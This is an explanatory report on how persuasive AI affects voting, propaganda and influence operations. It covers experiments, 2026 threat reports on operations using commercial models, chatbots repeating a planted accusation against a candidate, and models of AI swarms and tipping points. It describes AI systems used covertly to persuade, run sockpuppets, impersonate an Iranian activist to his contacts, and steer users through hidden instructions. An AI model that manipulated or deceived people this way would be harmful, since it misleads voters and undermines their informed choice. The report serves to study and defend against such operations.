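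The conspiracy experiments also suggest that people can find a conspiracy theory more plausible without becoming more eager to spread it. Chatbots that argued against a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. Chatbots that argued for it had little effect on the posts, even though they had raised belief in the theory.

### From a survey answer to a vote

An estimate that counts each changed survey answer as a changed vote can be too high or too low. It is too high if people change back before the election or don't vote. For example, Velez and colleagues found that one overt conversation about basic income changed 21 answers in 100 when they treated the survey as a ballot. If a third of that effect lasted until an election two months later, 7 changed answers would remain. If 60 percent of those people voted, the conversation would have changed about 4 votes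 in 100.

But the estimate can also be too low, because an opinion survey doesn't count existing supporters whom AI persuades to vote. Suppose that 100 adults are evenly split on a ballot measure and 30 people on each side plan to vote. One chatbot persuades 10 opponents to support the measure. Five of them still support it on election day, and three of those five, who had planned to vote against it, vote for it. The measure wins by 33 votes to 27. Another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets six supporters to vote who hadn't planned to, and the measure wins by 36 votes to 30. An opinion survey taken right after the conversations would show a gain of 10 points for the first chatbot and none for the second, though both produced a margin of six votes.

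For the same reason, a campaign can't rely on opinion experiments to choose its chatbot. The chatbot that persuades the most opponents in a survey may be bad at turning out supporters. A safety test that measures only opinions could also fail to detect a chatbot that is very good at turning out supporters.

The petition results may not apply to voting either. The chatbot asked people for a signature they could give within minutes, whereas voting usually requires them to remember weeks later and make some effort. In countries where public records show who voted, such as the United States, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to chatbots before an election and then check turnout, as Gerber and Green did with canvassing in New Haven. Because the ballot is secret, researchers who want to know whom people voted for would have to ask them, or randomly assign chatbots to whole districts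 and compare the official results.

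## AI persuasion in information warfare

Unlike charities and political campaigns, which can ask people openly for what they want, influence operations hide who is behind them. Besides writing persuasive material, their operators have to publish it through accounts or websites that look independent and get real people to notice it. AI can write the material, run the accounts and talk to anyone who replies. Operators may also benefit when chatbots pick up a planted story and repeat it to users.

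Using AI to write messages more cheaply and run extra accounts gives people more chances to see the messages, but people can still ignore them. Conversations with AI may persuade a larger share of the people who do engage. A chatbot that repeats a planted story could both reach more people and persuade more of them, because people go to chatbots for answers and often trust what they get.

### Propaganda written by a machine

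In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real covert propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. One of the six claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They then had GPT-3 write three articles on each one's topic.

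In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated how much they agreed with the claims on four of the topics without reading about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. The persuasion rates below are shares of the 75.6 percent who did not agree when they had read no article, and they assume that no article made anyone less likely to agree.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Persuasion rate |
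|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 30% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 28% |
| GPT-3 with better-written instructions | 46.4% | 29% |
| The same, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% | 37% |

A little human help therefore made GPT-3's articles as persuasive as the real propaganda. The last row probably overstates how persuasive they were, because the researchers chose the best article on each topic by its results in the same experiment, and some of those articles may have scored highest only by chance.

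These rates are high partly because few people had firm views on such obscure claims. They also measure belief in a claim, which is easier to change than a position on an issue. Someone who comes to believe that Saudi Arabia will help pay for the wall may still feel the same about the wall. The participants had also agreed to read the articles, and they answered right after reading them.

Readers also find falsehoods written by AI slightly harder to spot than those written by humans. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people from five countries scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by humans and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3.

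Newer models would probably write better propaganda than GPT-3 did. But operators already had articles that persuaded 30 percent of the readers who could be persuaded, so writing quality was probably not what limited them.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used its archive to find out what changed when the operators adopted AI.

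Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles word for word from partisan outlets. On 20 September it began using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, giving them a political slant. The date is easy to establish because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that. Something else, such as the number of staff, may still have changed at the same time. The range of topics also widened, and a measure of how many topics a typical article mixed rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45.

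Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the article's main point. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever set they read from. With only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness.

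The extra articles may not have brought in more readers, but Wack and colleagues think they mostly served to make DC Weekly look like a real newsroom while it planted more than a dozen invented stories. One of these claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. AI made the extra articles cheaper to produce, but the yacht story spread because people with their own audiences shared it.

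### How far the operations of 2026 spread

Companies that make AI models can sometimes see an influence operation being prepared, because the operators type their plans into a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these cases and rate most of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution of how far an operation's material has spread.

In Category One, an operation's material stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it typically appears on several platforms, but nobody outside the operation picks it up. In Category Three, there are signs of a real audience on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media have carried the material. The top two categories are for operations that gain still wider public attention or affect policy.

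The ratings below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (all 2026).

| Operation | Company | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and cartoons on US tariffs, probably from China | OpenAI | One |
| Batches of tweets on Kenyan politics | Anthropic | One |
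| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | Two |
| Election platform with about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia | Anthropic | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Anthropic | Two |
| Propaganda by three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Anthropic | Three |
| Fake news videos for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | Three |
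| Fake think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Three (low end) |
| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | OpenAI | Three (top end) |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Four (low end) |
| Pro-Russian articles under a fake scholar's name in African media | OpenAI | Four (low end) |
| Russian-directed radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Four |

None of the 13 operations got past Category Four. The category depends on where material appears, which can be a poor guide to how many people see it. Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, probably reached far more people than the Argentine operation, whose Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. But Rybar's operation is in Category Three because OpenAI didn't see mainstream news outlets amplify it, while the Argentine operation is in Category Four because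 regional news sites published some of its articles.

The companies also seem to apply the scale somewhat inconsistently. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it had spread across platforms without reaching real communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that this one had reached a wider audience. A difference of one category is therefore weak evidence that one operation had more impact than another.

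A Rybar operator used a single prompt to generate a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Because the same model wrote all the tweets at once, the difference in followers probably explains most of the difference in views. The most popular tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, whereas in the propaganda experiment, the real articles' persuasion rate was only 1.2 times that of GPT-3's unedited ones.

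Anthropic likewise found the widest real audiences where operators already had a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast daily. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts for live television. AI saved these outlets work, but they would have had their audiences without it. The French agency, which had to build an audience from nothing, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction.

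Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who misused Google's models. They mostly wanted help with research, writing and translation, and this help did not give their campaigns "breakthrough capabilities". Google also found a pro-Russian campaign elsewhere that had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists, but it regards this as an improvement on the campaign's old tactic of faking news videos.

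### Why low ratings are weak reassurance

Investigators may be more likely to discover weak operations than strong ones. Suppose 90 operations are weak and 10 are strong, and investigators find half of the weak ones but only a tenth of the strong ones. They will then know of 45 weak operations and one strong one, so strong operations will make up about 2 percent of known cases, although they are 10 percent of the total.

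An operation can escape exposure for years. The current version of DC Weekly had been online for about two and a half years when the BBC report appeared.

AI companies also see only how their own models are used. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other status reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no outside company could monitor them.

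A low rating may also mean that someone stopped the operation early. The posts OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi did badly, and the most popular image on one platform had 108 views. But according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The low reach in that case is evidence that the defences worked, so relaxing them because of it would be a mistake.

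There are reasons to doubt that many big successes remain hidden. An operation that reaches millions of people has to put its material where outsiders can see it, even if they can't tell who paid for it. Companies also tend to publish their most striking cases. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, so the average operation on its platform is probably less impressive than those in the table.

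The information that has emerged from governments is mainly about attempts at influence. *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Russia had begun new operations aimed at the US midterms, some of them using AI. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia had been the most aggressive online, with China and Iran also active. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing sources, that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened, which could make operations harder to catch.

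### Fake people who talk back

A sockpuppet is an account that pretends to belong to an independent person. Operators used sockpuppets long before AI, but somebody had to write each account's posts and remember its life story. The Malaysian platform, which an Istanbul technology company sold access to, managed about a thousand sockpuppets. Its operators used census and voter data to plan messages for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

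Operators can also use fake accounts to inflate a message's apparent reach. One request on the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Investigators and clients who judge reach by view counts may therefore overestimate it.

Some sockpuppets use someone else's audience instead of trying to build their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake personas, posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants, that encouraged a real influencer's criticism of the United States.

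The impersonation of the Iranian activist is the case closest to the persuasion experiments. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

AI can persuade people without announcing what it is, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The activist's contacts also believed they were talking to someone they knew, which may have made them easier to convince, but they hadn't agreed to a debate. Nobody knows whether any of them changed their minds.

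The operators compiled detailed files on dozens of people, so even with a very high success rate they would have converted only dozens. The operation could still cause harm, because they also collected the arrest histories of people inside Iran, who could be in danger if the files leaked.

### False stories in chatbot answers

On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video, which was probably AI-generated, reached more than 850,000 people on its first day, before X suspended the account sharing it. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard in which Google's Gemini and AI Overview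 and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning when asked about it.

The cause was probably what researchers call a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. In the first hours after a rumour starts, people searching for information may find almost nothing but the rumour. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but they list pages that people can judge for themselves, while a chatbot gives an answer. AI Overview even cited pages in support of its answer that didn't mention the matter.

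NewsGuard's tests show that chatbots can repeat a planted story, but not how many voters got such an answer. If 1 percent of the video's viewers had asked a chatbot about it, that would have been about 8,500 people. Most people who ask whether a candidate has faced a particular accusation have presumably heard it already. A chatbot that repeats the accusation therefore makes them more likely to believe a rumour they might otherwise have dismissed, rather than exposing them to a new one.

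According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or just benefited from them. Drozdiak reports deliberate grooming of chatbots as a concern. Some operations build sources that a chatbot might use. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings. The fake think tank that OpenAI exposed claimed famous experts such as Francis Fukuyama and had its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the think tank's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

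Outsiders who can't change a chatbot's instructions can still influence it by planting sources. A planted story is more limited than a hidden instruction, because it works only when people ask about the subject and may stop working once reliable reports appear. But a false story released two days before an election may last long enough to affect the vote.

### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents could work together and adapt by imitating how people behave in social groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, are among its co-authors, and *Science* published it in 2026. The paper says that AI could make it possible to manipulate beliefs and behaviour across whole populations, but that this is not inevitable.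 *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for Africa.

Older networks of fake accounts often post the same text repeatedly. This can work because people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility of using AI to reword the message for each account, which would make the repetition harder to notice.

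The chatbots in a swarm could each have a different personality, argue a little among themselves and gradually come to agree while a real person watches. That person might change their mind because everyone else seems to have done so. The experiments with a single chatbot don't test this social pressure, so they may understate how persuasive a swarm could be.

Parts of such a system already exist. In the operation that impersonated the activist, Anthropic found a shared AI agent with a long-term memory, which could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The Bangladeshi operation was the work of one man whose program wrote fake stories in batches with little supervision. (Anthropic counted at least 300 of them.)

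One reason for scepticism is that a larger operation may not reach more people. Most of the fake comments in the Argentine operation were replies to its own articles, and a larger swarm might also talk mainly to itself. If attention is the limiting factor, as Simon argues, adding more speakers won't increase the audience. Size can also make an operation easier to detect. The French agency's 70 websites looked independent, but investigators traced them all to one account because they shared the same infrastructure.

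Much therefore depends on whether AI accounts can get real people's attention without already having followers. The best evidence that they can is the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit. AI accounts there earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. They didn't need followers because people who start a discussion usually read the replies. But those people had asked for an argument. Success in a neighbourhood group or a fan forum, where people haven't asked for one, would be much stronger evidence for the warning.

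The operations in the table suggest that the technical obstacles to a swarm are falling faster than the social ones, though none of the operations comes close to manipulating a whole population.

### Confusing, silencing and dividing people

Many operations don't need to change anyone's position. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. To wear critics down, operators flooded their conversations with irrelevant posts, reported their accounts for invented violations and published their personal details. In one case, operators spread fake obituaries and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian.

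Flooding a forum with posts can hide an opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose critics of a government write all 100 of a forum's daily posts, and an operation adds 900 others. Someone who reads 20 posts at random will then see about two by critics instead of 20. The critics are just as numerous and convinced as before, but they look like a fringe, and some may stop posting. The quality of the added posts hardly matters, so cheap AI text is particularly well suited to flooding.

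An operation can also divide people without getting anyone to change sides. Suppose half of a population scores 40 on a 0–100 scale and the other half scores 60. An operation feeds each half stories about how dangerous the other is, and the scores move to 30 and 70. The gap between the halves has doubled, but the average is still 50 and the swayable share is zero because nobody has changed sides.

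The French agency's work could have this effect, because it rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Its motive was probably money. Other operators look for existing disputes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posted about data centres raising electricity prices, which already worried many Americans. OpenAI found no sign that the posts spread beyond the operation.

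Some influence operations target so few people that the share of the public they persuade doesn't measure their effect. The operation that Anthropic traced to officials in the United Arab Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. It also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. If the testimony had swayed a few diplomats, it might have affected policy on the war in Sudan without persuading any voters.

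Confusion is easy to overlook because an operation can confuse people without convincing them of a lie. Suppose 70 percent of people believe an accurate report of a massacre. An operation then publishes five conflicting false versions, and belief in the accurate report falls to 50 percent. The 20 percent who stopped believing it decide that nobody can know what happened. Researchers who asked only about the false versions would find that none had persuaded anyone. To detect the damage, they would have to ask whether people still believed the accurate report.

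## When a small swayed share changes an election or unsettles a society

In a two-way race, a side that trails by m points wins if a net share of just over m/2 percent of voters switch to it, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote and B leads A by 510 to 490, a margin of 2 points. If 11 of B's voters switch, A wins by 501 to 499. If A can gain votes only from people who would have stayed at home, it needs 21.

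The table applies this to the official results of five close contests.

| Contest | Margin | Margin in votes | Switchers needed | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 0.01 points | 537 | 269 | 0.005% |
| Georgia, US president, 2020 | 0.2 points | 11,779 | about 5,900 | 0.12% |
| Wisconsin, US president, 2024 | 0.9 points | 29,397 | about 14,700 | 0.43% |
| Polish presidential runoff, 2025 | 1.8 points | 369,591 | about 185,000 | 0.89% |
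| UK referendum on the EU, 2016 | 3.8 points | 1,269,501 | about 635,000 | 1.9% |

Most elections aren't this close. In a seat with a margin of 20 points, the last column would be over 10 percent.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Multiplying reach, engagement, net change and retention gives the share of an electorate that AI sways. The table shows this calculation with cautious inputs and then with high ones.

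| Step | Cautious | High | High divided by cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% see an advertisement for the chatbot | 50% already use the chatbot | 1 |
| Engagement | 0.9% | 28% | 31 |
| Net change | 1.4% | 7.2% | 5 |
| Retention | 14% | 60% | 4 |
| Swayed share of the electorate | 0.0009% | 0.6% | nearly 700 |

The cautious column describes a campaign that advertises a chatbot ten months before an American presidential election. The engagement figure is the response to the paid advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta. The net change is the rise in Trump's vote that Lin and colleagues measured, and the retention is what Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months.

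The high column describes a company whose chatbot argues openly for one candidate whenever the election comes up in the last weeks of a campaign. The 28 percent is the earlier estimate of how many users would discuss an election with a chatbot at least once in eight weeks, and it is probably too high. The 7.2 percent is Poilievre's gain in Canada, and the 60 percent comes from the three-week follow-up on social media by Velez and colleagues. The calculation also assumes that users would keep talking to a chatbot that campaigned.

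With the cautious inputs, AI would have swayed about 50 of Florida's six million voters in 2000, a fifth of the number needed to change the result. With the high inputs, it would have swayed about 21,000 people in Wisconsin in 2024. That would have been enough to change the result if they had all switched from Trump to Harris, but not if they had all been nonvoters persuaded to turn out for Harris. Even with the high inputs, AI would not have changed the result of the Polish runoff or the British referendum.

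Engagement matters most, because moving from its cautious figure to its high one multiplies the result by 31, compared with about 22 for net change and retention together. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues say that for digital content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them.

Spending all the money in one close state wouldn't solve this problem. Georgia has about 8 million adults. If every one of them saw the paid Meta advertisement, about 71,000 would have a conversation, and at the lasting gain of 5 points that Chen and colleagues assumed, about 3,500 would become supporters. That is fewer than the 5,900 switchers needed in 2020. This would cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars, which is very little for a presidential campaign, so the campaign would be limited by the number of people willing to talk rather than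 by money.

A hidden instruction in a popular chatbot avoids some of this difficulty because people already use the chatbot. The stealth experiment's estimate of 1 point on the ballot-style question already includes everyone who never heard an argument. If half of an electorate used the chatbot, the swayed share would be about 0.5 percent, close to the high case above. The margin of error ranges from no effect to almost 2 percent, but Velez and colleagues think even an effect this small could matter in a close race.

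A persuader can't know in advance which race will be that close, but a parliament has many races. Suppose a party loses 100 seats by margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 points. If a net 0.6 percent of voters in each seat switch to it, every margin shrinks by 1.2 points. The party then wins about six more seats, which could decide who governs in a closely divided parliament.

The calculation also treats stated voting intentions as votes, although the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to doubt that votes change when stated intentions do.

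### When both sides persuade

If two opposing campaigns each use AI to talk to 100 of the other's supporters and each converts 10, then 20 people change sides but the result stays the same. Anyone who looked only at the result would wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

The effects cancel out only if the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose each campaign's chatbot converts 10 percent of the people it talks to. If A's chatbot has 300 conversations with B's supporters while B's has 100 with A's, A gains 30 voters and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. A difference in how persuasive the chatbots are matters too, though less. In the November experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted 18.7 percent of people and Grok 4 converted 11.8 percent. If each campaign used one of them on 100 of its rival's supporters, the campaign with Claude would have a net gain of about 7 voters,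 compared with about 19 if its rival had no chatbot.

The effect of hearing from both sides is less clear, because each participant in the election experiments talked to only one chatbot, which argued for one candidate. A second chatbot arguing for the other candidate might undo the first one's effect, as later corrections did in the conspiracy experiments. Or the voter might settle on whichever side made more claims, in which case a small difference in speed could decide the contest.

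Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee a fair contest, because the developer decides which positions the model will argue for. Suppose two parties pay the same amount for a chatbot that argues for tax cuts but gives a balanced summary of the evidence when asked to argue for higher taxes. Only the party that favors tax cuts gets a chatbot that argues its case. The developer may not have intended this, since a rule against "divisive" content could have the same result if it affected one party's positions more than the other's.

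A developer might also want to promote its own views. Velez and colleagues point out that AI companies have a stake in basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI, and that Sam Altman chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that has studied it. They think a company is more likely to steer users on a subject like this than on abortion. Pushing users generally to the left or right would change the chatbot's answers on many topics, giving outside auditors more chances to notice.

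Competition limits how much power any one developer has. A party that one company's model refuses to help can go to another company, or train an open model to persuade. Competition gives little protection against a hidden instruction, since users don't know to look elsewhere.

### Who gains from cheap persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues describe how persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Governments, companies and large campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, and they could use AI to replace the professionals they now employ. Influence could also pass to the companies that build the models, even if everyone else had equal access.

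They also see how cheap persuasion could do the opposite, by helping a small charity or a local protest group compete with richer rivals. The canvassers in their study earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A conversation with the chatbot used by Chen and colleagues cost about 5 cents to run, so a group that could not hire the canvassers could afford thousands of chatbot conversations.

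The election arithmetic makes the first case look stronger, because a group with a good, cheap chatbot still has to find people who will use it. The small groups that gain most are those that people already come to, such as a tenants' association whose members want help writing to their council.

AI persuasion could also leave people better informed, since it seems to work by supplying a lot of information, but only if that information is true, and people are poor judges of that. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

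A chatbot should be compared with whatever it replaces. One that gets four claims in five right may leave a voter better off than a misleading attack advertisement would, but probably worse off than a careful newspaper article would. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people can absorb such a rapid stream of claims and pick out the ones that matter.

### Can a small minority tip a society?

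Some researchers argue that once a minority is large enough, the rest of society will follow without having to be won over one person at a time. If they are right, AI might need to persuade only a tenth or a quarter of a population.

The figure of a tenth comes from a computer model. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a population in which a few people always hold opinion A and everyone else starts with opinion B. At each step, a randomly chosen person states an opinion to someone else. A listener who holds only B and hears A then holds both. When a later conversation confirms one of the two opinions, that person drops the other.

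If fewer than 9.8 percent of people are committed to A, the old opinion, B, survives for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the population. In a whole country, that is practically forever. About 65 percent of people still hold only B when the committed share is just below 9.8 percent, but everyone quickly adopts A when it is just above.

The model makes this easy. Changing one's mind costs nothing, everyone outside the committed group is open to persuasion, and nobody is committed to B. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, removed the last of these assumptions:

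- With 10 percent committed to each side, the original majority for B survived.
- With 12.5 percent committed to A and 10 percent to B, most of the population soon switched to A, but B's committed supporters never did.
- With more than about 16 percent committed to B, there was no tipping point. Each addition to A's committed group brought only a gradual gain.

If a fifth of voters would never abandon each main party, this model predicts no tipping point at all.

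The historical evidence for a 10 percent threshold is weak. The first paper notes that the American civil rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10 percent of the population. But they had made up more than 10 percent throughout the nineteenth century, under slavery and then segregation. Belonging to a group is also different from being committed to a campaign, and many of the movement's supporters were not black.

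Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants paired up at random and each suggested a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who had been told to keep using a different one.

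In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 percent, about 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end, compared with 72 to 100 percent in the five groups where these people made up 25 to 31 percent. In one case, adding a single person turned failure into success. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the tipping point in this game lay between them.

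Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent isn't a universal figure and that their results don't match the models that predict 10 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reviews such research and puts the usual range at 20 to 30 percent, but adds that the share depends on who is connected to whom and how much people remember.

The game also differs from politics because participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match a stranger. A voter loses nothing by disagreeing with a stranger about immigration, and can keep that disagreement private because the ballot is secret. The result applies better to customs than to voting, such as which words people use or how rudely they may speak in a forum.

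People whom AI has swayed also differ from the minority in these studies, which never wavers and keeps promoting its view. Someone who changes their mind after a ten-minute conversation will often change it back within a few months and may never mention the subject to anyone. Persuading 10 percent of a population is therefore very different from creating a committed minority of that size.

AI accounts fit the role of a committed minority better than the people they persuade, because they can repeat one opinion indefinitely. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found in simulations that a committed minority could be about ten times smaller and still tip the majority if its members communicated much more than everyone else. Divisions between partisan communities made tipping harder in the same simulations.

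A small share of bots in a network might also change what people say without changing what they think. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer and silences others. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in a highly polarised network. Bots making up 2 to 4 percent of participants could be enough to make the view they supported dominate in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was.

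Two out of three is less impressive than it sounds, because the bots' side would have won about half the time anyway if the sides were evenly matched. The simulation also places the bots in a network where people pay attention to them. Keijzer and Mäs note in *The strength of weak bots* that real bots have usually had very little ability to contact human users, although their own simulation suggests that bots can sometimes spread falsehoods even so. Schroeder and colleagues report in their paper on AI swarms that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

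The figures are more plausible for a single online community than for a country. In a forum with 1,000 human members, 111 AI accounts would make up 10 percent of participants and 333 would make up 25 percent. The platform in Malaysia already ran about 1,000 accounts. In a country with 10 million adults, an operator would need 1.1 million accounts to reach 10 percent, and people would have to listen to them as much as to their friends and colleagues.

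### Polarisation

Chatbots can bring people closer to their opponents, at least briefly. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans either discussed a political issue with a chatbot or wrote an essay about it. When participants defended their own view and the chatbot argued for the other side, the gap between their opinions of the two sides narrowed by about 0.3 standard deviations.

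The evidence that the chatbot caused this is weaker. Only 58 people wrote essays, and the advantage over those who defended their own view in an essay was just short of statistical significance. Across all versions of the task, the chatbot was no better than the essay. Participants who defended their own view to the chatbot also became less supportive of democratic norms than those who did so in an essay, so thinking better of one's opponents doesn't necessarily make someone more committed to democracy.

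A persuader might want to increase polarisation. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policy it will want next year. Reversing a policy that 90 percent of people support would require changing the minds of 40 percent of the public, while reversing one with 51 percent support would require changing very few. The rulers therefore have a reason to keep opinion close to an even split, and cheaper persuasion lets them reach that split faster.

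When two rival groups take turns in power, an even split in opinion also makes it easy for the other side to win people back, so each group has a reason to push opinion far enough from an even split that reversing the shift would be expensive for its rival. In this version of the model, cheaper persuasion can either reduce or increase polarisation.

Kunievsky offers a theory but no evidence that any government behaves this way. Polarisation in the model means only an even split, so a country divided 50–50 over daylight saving time would count as completely polarised even if nobody felt strongly about it. The model also assumes that opinion stays the same until rulers change it again. If most of the effect of AI persuasion fades within ten months, rulers have much less reason to shape opinion now for a decision next year.

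### Trust in elections and in true information

The fear that AI will destroy trust in elections is mostly conjecture. Schroeder and colleagues describe how swarms might spread doubts about electoral commissions and courts until people accepted a postponed election or a rejected result. They say this could happen if platforms continue to reward coordinated and anonymous messages. The conspiracy experiments give this scenario some support, because AI raised people's belief in false theories. But accepting that the government may cancel an election is a much bigger step than believing a rumour about fraud.

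AI could damage trust without persuading any voters. In a race as close as Georgia's in 2020, switching only 0.12 percent of voters would change the result, and detecting an effect that small would take millions of survey answers. A losing candidate could therefore blame AI, and nobody could prove the candidate wrong. The more people have heard about superhuman persuasion, the more believable the accusation will be, so exaggerating what AI can do could also damage trust.

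People may also stop believing things that are true. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome being caught, because exposure makes everyone suspicious. They also suggest that people might dismiss real critics as bots. One possible benefit they mention is that readers could return to professional journalism.

Suppose someone sees 90 true reports and 10 false ones, and believes 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. After reading about AI fakes, the person becomes more suspicious of everything, and the figures fall to 60 and 20 percent. The person now believes two fewer false reports but also 18 fewer true ones. General suspicion is a poor defence when most of what people read is true. It would work better if people could direct it at the false reports, but there is little reason to expect that they can, given the participants who couldn't tell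 which persuaders were inaccurate.

The danger is probably greatest where a society is already close to violence. In their paper on Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues expect the most likely near-term threat to combine AI's speed and volume with trusted people who know the local culture. They think full AI swarms do not exist yet but are a plausible next step.

In such places, starting a riot doesn't require persuading a majority or changing anyone's opinion for long. In a city of a million people, 0.1 percent is a crowd of 1,000, and they need to believe a false report of a massacre only for an evening. In the petition experiments, chatbots got people to act within minutes, but signing a petition at home carries none of the risks of joining a riot.

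## Setting danger thresholds and testing safeguards

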